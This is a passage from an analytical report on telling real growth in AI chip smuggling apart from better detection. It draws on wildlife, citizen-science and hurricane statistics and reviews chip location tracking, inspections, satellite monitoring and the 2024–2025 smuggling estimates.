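A bigger problem is that the number of natural deaths varies. In eastern Africa, the poached share fell from 50 percent of 495 carcasses in 2008 to 29 percent of 952 in 2009. This implies that the number of poached carcasses rose slightly, from about 248 to 276, while the number of others rose from about 247 to 676. Rangers may have found a much larger share of all carcasses while poaching fell by more than half, or a severe drought in Kenya may have killed many more elephants while poaching hardly changed. Burn and colleagues repeated the analysis without the two Kenyan sites affected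 by the drought, and the overall trend stayed much the same except in 2002. That supports the trend across all sites, but it doesn't show which explanation is right for eastern Africa.

Patrols that follow up tips about poaching also find more poached carcasses than natural ones. If this bias stays constant, the trend is still reliable, but comparisons between sites are not. Later studies still use the poached share of carcasses but acknowledge these weaknesses. *African elephant poaching rates correlate with local poverty*, which used 18,007 African carcasses, lists varying natural mortality among the data's limitations. *Drivers and facilitators of the illegal killing of elephants* considers the share relatively robust to changes in patrol effort and includes rainfall in its model to partly control for drought.

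Records from volunteer naturalists pose a similar problem, because volunteers note the species they see but rarely how long they looked. In *Statistics for citizen science*, Isaac, van Strien and colleagues tested 11 ways of estimating trends from such records, ten of which use records of other species as a correction. They simulated ten years of visits to 1,000 sites with 26 species. In most tests the species of interest was stable, so any trend detected was a false alarm.

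When the number of visits doubled, the uncorrected count failed, but most of the other methods still worked. When the chance of noticing the species on a visit rose from 40 to 50 percent, as it might after a better field guide came out, almost every method gave more false alarms. When half of the other species declined by 30 percent, several methods reported false trends, and three completely missed a real decline in the species of interest. The last two problems also arise in the airport example, where officers learned to recognize servers and the other contraband changed.

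Only two methods, both occupancy models like the one for warehouses described earlier, withstood the change in noticeability. They need repeated visits, which Isaac and colleagues inferred from the species records. If a volunteer recorded any species in a meadow on June 3, somebody was there that day, so the lack of a butterfly record is some evidence that the butterfly was absent. In the same way, a seizure of undeclared phones shows that inspectors were working that day. Seizure records would still omit days when inspectors searched and found nothing.

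For chips, the best comparison is probably other electronics shipped under false descriptions, because smugglers hide them in similar ways and the same officers find them. Using several comparison series is safer than using one. If finds of chips triple while finds of phones rise 2.5 times and finds of hard drives rise fourfold, the estimated chip flow grows by 20 percent when compared with phones but shrinks by 25 percent when compared with hard drives. The analyst would then need a reason to trust one comparison more than the other.

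### Smugglers who appear more than once

If some smugglers appear in a list several times, the pattern of repeats gives a clue about how many never appear. In 1987 the statistician Anne Chao derived a lower bound that uses only the number of individuals seen once and the number seen twice. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao’s inequality*, review its later use for estimating numbers of species. The bound is:

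total ≥ n + f1² / (2 × f2)

Here n is the number of different smugglers named, f1 is the number named once and f2 is the number named twice. Suppose 40 smugglers are named in news reports, 28 of them once, 8 twice and 4 more often. The formula gives 40 + 784 / 16, or 89, so at least 49 other smugglers probably were not named. Because so few smugglers are named more than once, the usual 95 percent interval is wide, from about 58 to 171.

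The formula is exact on average if all smugglers are equally conspicuous and reports about them arrive independently. If the average number of reports per smuggler is m, the expected shares of smugglers with no reports, one report and two reports are e^−m, m × e^−m and m² × e^−m / 2. Squaring the share with one report and dividing by twice the share with two gives the share with none. When some smugglers are more conspicuous than others, the result is too low. *Convergence of Chao Unseen Species Estimator* derives this from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

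The bound also changes less than the raw count when surveillance changes. Suppose there are 200 smugglers, half averaging one news report a year and the other half averaging 0.1. About 73 would appear in the news, and the bound would be about 128. If reporters doubled their efforts, the number in the news would rise 44 percent, to about 105, but the bound would rise only 7 percent, to about 137.

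The method fails when news reports copy one another, because a copied story looks like a second sighting. A smuggler who changes company names causes the opposite error, because one person then looks like two people who were each named once. The table applies both errors to the list of 40.

| Situation | Named | Named once | Named twice | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reports, correct names | 40 | 28 | 8 | 89 |
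| A second outlet copies 10 of the stories about smugglers named once | 40 | 18 | 18 | 49 |
| Four of the smugglers named twice appear under two company names | 44 | 36 | 4 | 206 |

In the last row, the result is no longer a lower bound. False detections have a similar effect, since most wrongly accused companies will be named only once. *A modification of Chao’s lower bound estimator in the case of one-inflation* (Böhning, Kaskasamkul and van der Heijden) offers a correction for lists with too many single sightings. It is better to fix the list first, by tracing each article to its origin and counting two articles based on the same indictment as one sighting.

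*No News Is Good News* (Hendrix and Salehyan, 2015) compares Associated Press and Agence France-Presse reports of conflict in Africa, using the two-list method described earlier. It estimates that the agencies together captured about 76 percent of events and missed a much smaller share of the more significant ones. If the agencies' reporters followed up each other's stories, 76 percent is too high. A chip list built from the news will probably also miss small traders more often than large ones. The bound is on the number of smugglers, and 89 smugglers could be moving any number of chips.

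### Rebuilding the missing log

Other archives sometimes show how much surveillance there was. Before satellites, for example, meteorologists learned of hurricanes at sea mainly from ships that met them, and archives still hold the ships' positions. Vecchi and Knutson's *Estimating Annual Numbers of Atlantic Hurricanes Missing from the HURDAT Database* uses these positions to estimate how many hurricanes the official record missed between 1878 and 1965.

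The researchers took the track of each hurricane from the satellite era and placed it over the ship positions of an earlier year. A hurricane counted as detectable if its hurricane-force winds reached land. Otherwise, it counted only if ships came within its storm winds at two separate times, including at least once within its hurricane-force winds. They repeated this for every hurricane and every earlier year, then added the average number of undetectable hurricanes for each year to that year's recorded count.

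The correction added about three hurricanes a year at the start of the record and half a hurricane a year just before the satellite era, with peaks during both world wars, when fewer ships reported. The recorded count had risen by 1.42 hurricanes per century, a statistically significant increase. After the correction, the count fell by 1.01 per century, a change too small to distinguish from no trend. Hurricanes that struck the United States, which were easier to notice, showed no significant increase either.

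*Changes in Atlantic major hurricane frequency since the late-19th century* (Vecchi, Landsea and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to 1851–2019. The recorded number of major hurricanes had roughly tripled, but after correction the remaining increase was only marginally significant. The method assumes that ships' observations were perfect, that earlier hurricanes were like recent ones, and that captains didn't steer around storms. If captains did steer around them, ships missed more hurricanes than the correction allows for.

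For chips, an analyst could count only the cases this year that an earlier year's sources would have revealed, as maritime analysts do after a break in coverage. Suppose there were 20 cases then and 60 now, and 36 of the 60 were found only through a kind of record that nobody searched in the earlier year. The earlier sources would have revealed the other 24, so the comparable growth factor is 24 / 20, or 1.2.

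Here the analyst should not copy the hurricane researchers' last step, which would add the 36 missed cases to the earlier 20. The total of 56 makes growth look like only 7 percent. This step assumes that the earlier year's sources missed as many cases then as they would miss today, so it hides growth in the flow. This matters less for hurricanes, whose numbers vary around a fairly similar level, than for a trade that could double in a year.

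Several archives could substitute for missing records of the search for chips. A satellite operator's image catalog shows when a camera passed over a site, but not whether anyone examined the image. Court dockets show how many export-control cases prosecutors filed each year. Cases unrelated to chips are a better guide to prosecutors' effort, because the number of chip cases also depends on how much chip smuggling there is. But filings lag behind the investigations that lead to them.

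Analysts can also use the number of news articles as a proxy for reporters' effort. Suppose articles about AI chip exports rise from 200 to 500 while reported smuggling cases triple. Dividing the threefold rise in cases by the 2.5-fold rise in articles gives an estimated 20 percent growth in smuggling. But if 20 of the original 200 articles and 140 of the later 500 were about newly discovered cases, those cases caused some of the increase in coverage. Excluding those articles, coverage only doubled, from 180 to 360, and the estimated growth in smuggling is 50 percent.

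Article counts also give every article equal weight. *Unreported Realities*, a study of data drawn from news media, cites evidence that foreign journalists' relationships with local fixers affect which stories they can get. One good contact in Johor could therefore reveal more smuggling than a hundred extra articles from Washington while barely changing the count.

### How much better would detection have to be?

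If no archive or comparison series is available, an analyst can still state a range for the detection probability in each period and calculate what it implies. By the count equation, the lowest possible growth in the flow is:

growth in the detected count × lowest earlier detection probability / highest later detection probability

The upper limit uses the highest earlier probability and the lowest later one.

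Suppose the detected count triples, and the analyst believes that surveillance caught between 10 and 30 percent of shipments before and between 10 and 60 percent after. The lowest possible growth factor is 3 × 10 / 60, or 0.5, and the highest is 3 × 30 / 10, or 9, so smuggling may have halved, grown ninefold, or changed by any amount in between.

That range does not account for chance variation in the counts. If the counts were 20 and 60, the 95 percent interval for their ratio would run from about 1.8 to 5, and the limits on growth would widen to about 0.3 and 15.

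The range can narrow considerably if the analyst knows something about how surveillance changed. If there is good reason to think detection didn't get worse, the upper limit falls from 9 to 3. If detection at most doubled, the lower limit rises from 0.5 to 1.5, so smuggling must have grown, leaving chance aside.

The ranges need a justification that doesn't depend on the counts. An analyst who chose 20 to 30 percent before and 20 to 40 percent after would get growth by a factor of 1.5 to 4.5, and could present it as proof that smuggling rose, even though the choice of ranges produced that result. A careful analyst therefore sets the ranges before looking at the counts and says where they came from.

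It is often easier to calculate how much detection would have to improve to explain the entire increase in counts. If counts triple, the detection rate would have to triple too. A rate of 10 percent would have to rise to 30 percent, which may be plausible after a large increase in staff. A rate of 20 percent would have to rise to 60 percent, and a rate of 30 percent to 90 percent. If surveillance already caught more than a third of shipments, better detection cannot explain the entire increase, because the rate cannot exceed 100 percent.

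In the example, the analyst doesn't believe that detection can exceed 60 percent, so anyone who thinks earlier detection was above 20 percent must conclude that smuggling grew. People who disagree about the trend can then argue about whether earlier detection was below 20 percent and whether it has since at least tripled. Budgets, interviews with investigators or a small test with dummy shipments could provide evidence on both.

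An analyst can also calculate a tipping point for false detections. If all 20 earlier cases were real and the detection probability stayed the same, at least 40 of the later 60 would have to be false for smuggling not to have grown. The analyst can then check whether that many were false by reviewing the cases one by one.

### Jumps on known dates

The fifth method is to look for a sudden change in the count when surveillance is known to have changed, such as when a customs service installed new scanners or a newspaper hired a team to cover the trade. If the flow was steady around that date, the jump measures the improvement in detection:

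improvement in detection = detections per month after the date ÷ detections per month before it

For example, Landsea, Vecchi and colleagues (2010) found in *Impact of duration thresholds on Atlantic tropical cyclone counts* that the number of recorded Atlantic storms lasting two days or less had risen from fewer than one a year around 1900 to about five a year since 2000. The number of longer storms had risen little, if at all. Ships could easily miss a storm that lasted only a day, so better observation should have raised the count of short storms most.

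Villarini, Vecchi and colleagues (2011), in *Is the recorded increase in short-duration North Atlantic tropical storms spurious?*, found that the record averages 0.58 short storms a year from 1878 to 1943 and 2.58 from 1944 to 2008. The jump roughly coincides with the end of the Second World War and the start of reconnaissance flights. They also looked for a physical explanation in tropical Atlantic sea temperatures, which helped predict the number of longer storms whichever starting year they chose, but did not help explain the long-term record of short ones. They concluded that changes in observation had probably inflated the increase substantially, but that some of it might be real.

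Small consignments of chips are like short storms in that surveillance misses them more easily. If reports of small consignments jump after a new unit starts work while reports of very large ones stay steady, better detection is the more likely explanation. But smugglers may also have started splitting their loads, and with only a handful of large cases a year, a steady count is weak evidence that large consignments haven't changed.

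Suppose officers find 10 shipments in the year before new scanners arrive, 25 in the year after and 40 in the year after that. If the flow of shipments was steady when the scanners arrived, detection improved by a factor of 2.5. Dividing the fourfold rise in finds by 2.5 gives an estimated 1.6-fold rise in shipments. This equals 40 / 25, so the correction is equivalent to discarding the data from before the scanners. The 95 percent interval runs from about 0.97 to 2.6, so even this smaller rise could be due to chance.

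The method's weak point is its assumption of a steady flow. Governments often tighten a rule and fund its enforcement at the same time, and a new rule can push buyers toward smugglers. The jump in the counts then reflects both more smuggling and more enforcement. The method also misses gradual changes, such as reporters slowly getting better at reading Chinese procurement records. Finally, the analyst has to choose the dates in advance, because any three years of monthly counts will contain a biggest jump, and the analyst can probably find some event to explain it.

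Recording both the shipment date and the discovery date of each case can help distinguish better detection from more smuggling. When detection improves, the number of cases discovered jumps, but the shipments may be spread over several years. A sudden increase in smuggling should instead produce a cluster of shipments after a particular date, once the analyst has allowed for delays in discovery.

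### Which method to use

The table ranks the methods by how much information they need, starting with the least.

| Method | What it needs | What it gives | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds and tipping points | Two counts and defensible ranges for detection | A range for growth in the flow | The ranges are guesses |
| Break test | Dated detections and known dates of changes in surveillance | The size of a jump in detection | The flow changed on the same date |
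| Chao's lower bound | Names and independent sightings | A minimum number of smugglers | Copied reports or changed names |
| Comparison series | A second count from the same searchers | Growth in the flow | The other trade changed, or the searchers got better at finding chips in particular |
| Reconstructed effort | An archive of past surveillance and the source of each detection | Growth in the flow | The archive shows activity but not attention |

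Bounds are a good place to start because they need little information and show how much is left for the other methods to determine. A comparison series is usually the next thing to try, since a customs service that publishes chip seizures often publishes other seizures too. Reconstructing effort takes the most work, but it can reveal which sources produced the increase. Agreement between two methods is useful only if they don't depend on the same assumption. For example, a comparison series and a break test would both be misleading if new scanners were especially good at spotting servers.

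An analyst should report that the direction of change is unknown when a plausible improvement in detection, together with chance, could account for the whole increase in the count and no other evidence rules that out. In the airport example, the comparison series gave a growth factor of 1.2 with an interval from 0.7 to 2.0, and the bounds ran from 0.5 to 9 even before allowing for chance. Both ranges include a decline and an increase, so an analyst with only this evidence shouldn't report that smuggling grew by 20 percent, or that it stayed level, since a doubling would also fit. If chip detections had instead risen from 20 to 200 while the comparison series rose from 200 to 500, the estimated growth factor would be 4, with an interval from about 2.4 to 6.6. The analyst could then report that smuggling had grown, unless officers' ability to find chips had improved at least 2.4 times as much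 as their ability to find everything else.

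## How well can imperfect sensors track AI chips and data centers after delivery?

The methods described so far start from cases that somebody happened to find. Tracking after delivery would start from the list of chips sold, so an analyst would know how many chips had passed a check and how many had failed. The checks could use signals from the chips, inspector visits, or satellite and electricity data about buildings.

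### What a chip's reply time reveals

A server sends a chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a private key stored in the hardware. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far away it can be. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and the message has to travel both ways, so:

maximum distance in kilometers = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

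If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 8 milliseconds over fiber-optic cable, it must be inside a circle around the server with a radius of 800 kilometers. Kuala Lumpur is inside that circle, while mainland China is more than 2,000 kilometers away. Even a radio link at the speed of light would widen the radius only to 1,200 kilometers. Busy networks and indirect cables add delay, so a slow reply could come from a nearby chip. Reply times can therefore prove that a chip is near a server, but not that it has left. With several servers, the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

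The method is weakest near borders. China is less than 150 kilometers from Hanoi, so a chip in Hanoi would have to respond to a local server within about 1.4 milliseconds to rule out a location across the border. Reply times are almost useless for Hong Kong, which borders Shenzhen.

According to TechSpot, Tim Fist, co-author of the CNAS smuggling estimate, expects the method to identify the country a chip is in. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) cites a Reuters report from December 2025 that Nvidia's own version could do the same. Neither account gives a measured error rate. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for location rules, says that working prototypes exist on H100s, but a prototype on a cooperative owner's machine is an easy test. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*,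 consider theft of the private key the main security problem, because anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

A chip that doesn't reply may be in China, but it may also be in a warehouse, under repair, or in a data center that its owner keeps off the internet. Suppose a maker has sold 10,000 chips, of which 200 are in China and silent. If 5 percent of the other 9,800 are silent for innocent reasons, there are 690 silent chips, and 29 percent of them are diverted. If new deliveries then leave 15 percent of the lawful chips waiting for installation, the number of silent chips rises to 1,670 without any new diversion.

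A chip's past replies help investigators interpret its silence, as a ship's past AIS signals do when it stops transmitting. A chip that replied daily for six months and then stopped is more suspicious than one that has always replied irregularly, and its last reply gives an earliest date for the diversion. Smugglers who ship servers onward before anyone installs them leave no reply history. To catch those cases, the seller would need to set a deadline for each chip's first reply.

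### Nvidia's software and the customers who install it

Nvidia introduced its Fleet Intelligence tracking software in 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. Customers install on their servers an open-source program that sends data such as temperature and power use to Nvidia's cloud service. According to Nvidia's technical description, the service also checks daily that chips are genuine and that nobody has tampered with their configuration. The check works on the Blackwell generation and the newer Vera Rubin, but not on Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200, which appear in several smuggling cases.

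Verifying that a chip is genuine doesn't show where it is. Nvidia's description says machines are grouped by the site where the customer enrolled them. It doesn't mention measuring reply times, although Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* says the company had developed a way to do so by December 2025. The article also says Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer.

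In November 2026, Nvidia began requiring enrollment from Southeast Asian cloud companies that want official partner status, which brings preferred access to chips. On November 30, it announced a wider requirement for some overseas cloud companies that specialize in AI, and said it would check customers' sites after delivery (CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*). TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no starting date and didn't explain how audits would verify location. Nvidia also hasn't disclosed any penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

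The software covers more than 100,000 processors, very roughly half a percent of the worldwide total that Koopmanschap and Barten used. That total also includes other makers' chips.

While enrollment is voluntary, the covered chips are also an unrepresentative sample. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, doubts that the software can do much against smuggling, because operators can decline it. Suppose that 10 of 100 cloud companies divert chips, and that 54 of the 90 honest companies enroll but only one diverter does. Even if tracking exposes every enrolled diverter, an analyst will find diversion at one in 55 companies, or 1.8 percent, when the true share is 10 percent. If enrollment then becomes compulsory and everyone complies, the number of exposed diverters will rise from one to ten, even though diversion has not increased.

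Nvidia's November requirement moves partway toward the compulsory case, but it leaves out buyers that aren't AI cloud companies, such as universities and server resellers. A front company can also refuse to enroll and buy from a less careful seller, though Nvidia would then at least know which company to look at.

### The Chip Security Act

Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill would have required chipmakers to build in location verification before export. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a softer version 42 to 0. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, this version didn't force companies to adopt location tracking or remote shutdown, and it let the Commerce Department waive some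 rules.

The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. It was not yet law as of December 4, 2026. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that House and Senate leaders, and the last committee chairman whose consent was needed, had agreed to include it in the annual defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so enactment is likely.

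Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations and location signals as the options in the draft. The choice matters to analysts because location signals could produce a dated record for every connected chip, while the reliability of an attestation depends on the company that signs it.

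The March text gave the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, and applied it to chips exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. If the final text keeps these terms, tracking may not begin until late 2027, and it would not cover chips already installed abroad unless they were later re-exported or transferred. Any count of missing chips would then rise for years simply because more chips were being tracked.

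### Checking a sample of chips

Inspectors can't examine every chip in a large data center, so they check a random sample. Let f be the fraction of chips missing, n the number of checks, and s the sensitivity, meaning the chance that a check on a missing chip reveals that it is missing. Each check exposes a problem with probability f × s. The chance that at least one of n checks does so is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f × s)^n

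If 5 percent of the chips are missing, the chance that 60 checks detect at least one missing chip is about 95 percent when the sensitivity, s, is 1 and 78 percent when s is 0.5. At the lower sensitivity, it takes 119 checks to reach 95 percent.

The chance of detection depends on the fraction of chips missing, so sampling can miss a large loss at a large site. If 500 chips are missing from a site that should have 10,000, 60 perfect checks will probably reveal the loss. If 500 are missing from a site that should have 100,000, the chance of detection with the same 60 checks falls to 26 percent.

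Inspectors must draw the sample from the seller's records and ask to see the chips with those serial numbers. If they choose from the chips on the racks, they will never pick a missing one. The timing of visits should also be unpredictable. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the March text calls for "periodic" audits, a term that doesn't require random or short-notice visits. This source is a blog post, and Rehman disclaims legal expertise.

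Sensitivity can be well below 1 because a company may show inspectors false hardware. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that the scheme used replica servers to deceive inspectors, according to Exame. More checks don't help if the same deception works every time. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the inspectors can recognize the false hardware at all. If they can, 60 checks give a 95 percent chance of detection, and if they can't, the chance is zero. The overall chance is therefore 48 percent, compared with the 78 percent that the formula gives for s = 0.5. The formula gives a higher figure because it assumes that each check succeeds or fails independently.

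An analyst also needs to know how many sites the inspectors visit. If they choose one site in ten at random each year, a site with 5 percent of its chips missing has a 9.5 percent chance of being caught that year, even when every check is perfect. If the inspectors caught two such sites, the analyst would estimate a total of about 21, though an estimate based on only two finds is very rough.

Nuclear inspections are the closest precedent. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that an early system built around declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. The strongest later system, which also lets inspectors investigate suspect sites, has had no known major failure, though an unnoticed failure wouldn't be on record. Chip inspectors have one advantage because they can use sales records to discover that a chip is missing, even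 if they never learn where it went.

But the records have to be good enough to compare. In autumn 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said of Megaspeed that the company had "counted every one" of its deployed chips, Tom's Hardware reports. That doesn't explain the 50,000-chip gap between Megaspeed's imports and Nvidia's inventory, because even a complete count of installed chips excludes any the company never installed.

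### What satellites and electricity records show

Data centers give off heat and draw power, so outsiders can sometimes find them without the owner's help. Koopmanschap and Barten estimated how these signs weaken as a site gets smaller.

| Computing capacity | Power draw | Cooling visible from outside | Lawful sites it could be mistaken for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | About 10 megawatts | Large cooling towers, unusual for a building of about 2,000 square meters | Several hundred to over a thousand data centers, plus smelters, paper mills and other heavy users |
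| 1,000 H100-equivalents | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Thousands of data centers, plus large hospitals, hotels and cold stores |
| 100 H100-equivalents | About 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-meter container | Millions of American businesses |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. Aircraft take sharper pictures, but unlike satellites they need permission to enter the airspace, and they too show only a site's exterior. Electricity records require the utility's cooperation and miss sites that generate their own power. Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out that an owner could deliberately hide even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

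The 10-megawatt limit rests on a single test of one image classifier. The classifier found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The largest of those four drew 3.2 megawatts, so the test had no site between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. With only four small sites tested, the true detection rate for such sites could still be as high as 60 percent, and the real limit could be well below 10 megawatts.

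Scher and Thiergart argue for monitoring both chips and data centers but concentrating on chips. Developers can increasingly spread AI training over many sites, so a search for one huge building may miss it. Covert data centers may also be hard to find, while only a few companies make the chips and their key components. Scher and Thiergart are writing about a treaty on AI development, under which an undeclared data center may itself be a violation. The case for tracking chips is even stronger for smuggling, because data centers are legal in China and finding one doesn't reveal whose chips it holds. A site holding only the 400 A100s from the Florida case would probably also be too small for satellites to pick out.

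Analysts can estimate a data center's capacity from outside, as they have for Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the site has 170 megawatts of power for computing equipment and the computing capacity of 81,000 H100 chips. Epoch AI reports that this is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center.

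The analysts first used satellite images to judge when each building began operating. In March 2026, Building 4 had cooling towers, but no water vapor was rising from them and a crane still stood over the building. In May, colored streaks in the image showed that some fans were turning, and cars were parked outside. The analysts therefore counted the building as operational, though it could have started at any time in the two months between the images.

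They then combined a model of the cooling equipment's power needs with company disclosures and information about which chips Huawei had available. The images alone couldn't have shown how many chips there were. For example, Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by the area's reported rack occupancy of about 76 percent. The estimate of 81,000 would rise to about 107,000 if every rack were full and fall to about 53,000 if only half were.

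The type of chip matters even more. Epoch AI assumes that Horinger uses Huawei's own Ascend chips, which provide about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 1,000 for Nvidia H100s. The same 170 megawatts could support roughly 170,000 H100-equivalents if the halls held H100s. Nothing suggests that Horinger holds smuggled chips, but satellite images couldn't reveal them because the fans and vapor would look much the same with either type of chip.

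### When false alarms outnumber diversions

Suppose a tracking system monitors a million chips, of which 5,000 are in China illegally. It flags 90 percent of those chips and mistakenly flags 2 percent of the rest. These rates are invented, but they would be good for many detectors.

| | Chips | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Diverted | 5,000 | 4,500 |
| Where they should be | 995,000 | 19,900 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 24,400 |

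Only 18 percent of the alarms are real. An analyst who reported 24,400 diverted chips would be off by a factor of nearly five.

Alarm counts are also a poor guide to trends in diversion. If the number of diverted chips doubled to 10,000, alarms would rise only 18 percent, to 28,800. If diversion stayed the same but a change in network routing raised the false-alarm rate from 2 to 3 percent, alarms would rise 41 percent.

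An analyst who knows both rates can correct for them:

diverted chips = (alarms − false-alarm rate × all chips) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In this case, the estimate is (24,400 − 20,000) / 0.88, or 5,000. But if the analyst believes the false-alarm rate is 1 percent, the estimate is about 16,200, and at 2.5 percent it is below zero.

Requiring a second alarm before acting would help if the errors were independent. It would leave 4,050 real alarms and about 400 false ones, so 91 percent would be real. But a chip behind a slow network connection will probably look just as suspicious when tested again the next day. An inspector checking the serial number would make different mistakes from the network test, so a visit is a better second check.

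### Testing the trackers on known chips

An analyst can measure the false-alarm rate using chips whose location an inspector has just confirmed. If the system misplaces 40 of 2,000 such chips, the rate is 2 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 1.5 to 2.7 percent. For a million chips, that means 15,000 to 27,000 false alarms, a range too wide to reveal 4,500 real alarms. Estimating the rate to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 75,000 chips. Nvidia's enrolled fleet is large enough, but an independent party would have to confirm where the chips are. The test would also need many sites, because chips at one site share a network and tend to fail together.

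The detection rate is harder to measure because it requires chips that are away from their registered location. An owner could lawfully move 50 test chips to another country without telling the tracker's operators. If the tracker noticed 45 of them, its detection rate would be 90 percent for owners who don't tamper with the software. Smugglers will tamper with it, so the rate for smuggled chips would be lower, as with the planted crates described earlier. Satellite analysts can run a similar test by estimating the power of data centers and comparing their estimates with figures the owners have published.

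Tracking would also produce records of what was monitored, which current estimates lack. A useful log would show which chips the system covered on each date, when each chip last responded, which sites inspectors visited, and how many checks found nothing wrong. An analyst could then divide confirmed diversions by the number of chips covered and compare years using only the customers enrolled in both.

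Outsiders would benefit from chip tracking only if someone published the totals. In 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security had no information on where exported chips were, according to TechSpot. Nvidia's service lets customers show where their chips are during the bureau's audits, but it doesn't require anyone to publish the totals.

### Privacy, security and cost

Data center owners may not want a foreign government to know where their machines are or what they do. Scher and Thiergart answer that a chip's reply times could reveal only its general location, and that inspectors wouldn't have to visit. Baker points out that nearly all countries have disclosed the sites of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union shared the locations of nuclear weapon bases. The precedent is weaker than it sounds because those countries had agreed to the exchange by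 treaty, while a Malaysian cloud company would be disclosing its sites to the United States in return for chips.

The security objection is that hackers could exploit a tracking function, or that the manufacturer could use it to shut chips down. Nvidia says its program only reads data and can't change how a server is set up, and anyone can inspect the code. An earlier draft of the Chip Security Act prohibited features that weaken cybersecurity or disable chips without due process, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The CAIS Action Fund points to on-site audits as the alternative for owners who keep their chips offline. Audits would give those owners more privacy, but an analyst would get one observation per visit instead of one per day.

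Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that industry groups have called the bill's tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a feasibility review first. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But according to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, though never in writing, that the company could do the tracking. Nvidia's new requirement for overseas customers makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible when owners cooperate. Neither side has published a test of whether tracking works against owners who don't cooperate.

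Nvidia gives the software away, and the CAIS Action Fund argues that adding location to data that chips already transmit would take little work. Inspections cost more, but Baker roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspecting AI chips under a treaty would be no higher than what countries accept for nuclear inspections, provided the rules cover only large-scale development in data centers.

Transformer also describes a fear that foreign buyers will avoid American chips that come with surveillance. They have few alternatives for now. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. Some buyers might instead pay extra for older chips without tracking, which would expand a trade that the new sensors couldn't detect.

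## Did chip smuggling grow from 2024 to 2026, or was more of it found?

Compulsory tracking of AI chips had not begun by December 2026, so claims about recent growth in smuggling depend on estimates, court cases and press reports. The three published estimates stop at the end of 2025, leaving only individual cases for 2026.

### Two years of estimates and one detection rate

Epoch AI splits its estimate by year and compares it with those from CNAS and ChinaTalk. The CNAS figures cover only 2024 and the ChinaTalk figures used here cover only 2025, so the last two rows of the table combine figures from different analysts.

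| Estimate | 2024 median (90% interval) | 2025 median (90% interval) | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chips | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 1.7 |
| Epoch AI, H100-equivalents | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) | 3.0 |
| CNAS, then ChinaTalk, chips | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 1.6 |
| CNAS, then ChinaTalk, H100-equivalents | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 3.0 |

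Epoch AI's median estimates imply that the computing capacity of smuggled chips roughly tripled from 2024 to 2025. In those estimates, smugglers moved about 1.7 times as many chips and the average chip was about 1.8 times as powerful, so capacity would have grown by about 80 percent even if the number of chips had stayed level. The average chip became more powerful because smugglers began moving more of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Epoch AI assumes that about 83 percent of the chips smuggled in 2024 were older Hoppers, while 2025's were about half Hoppers and half Blackwells. Its case list implies that one B200, a Blackwell chip, is about as powerful as 2.5 H100s, which are Hoppers.

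None of the estimates allows for different detection rates in 2024 and 2025. CNAS and ChinaTalk state no rate, and Epoch AI applies a single range to both years. If 20 percent of the chips smuggled in 2024 were detected and 33 percent of those smuggled in 2025, an estimate that assumed a single rate would show a 1.7-fold rise even if the number smuggled had not changed. The detection rate would have to rise from 20 to 60 percent to produce a false threefold rise in capacity.

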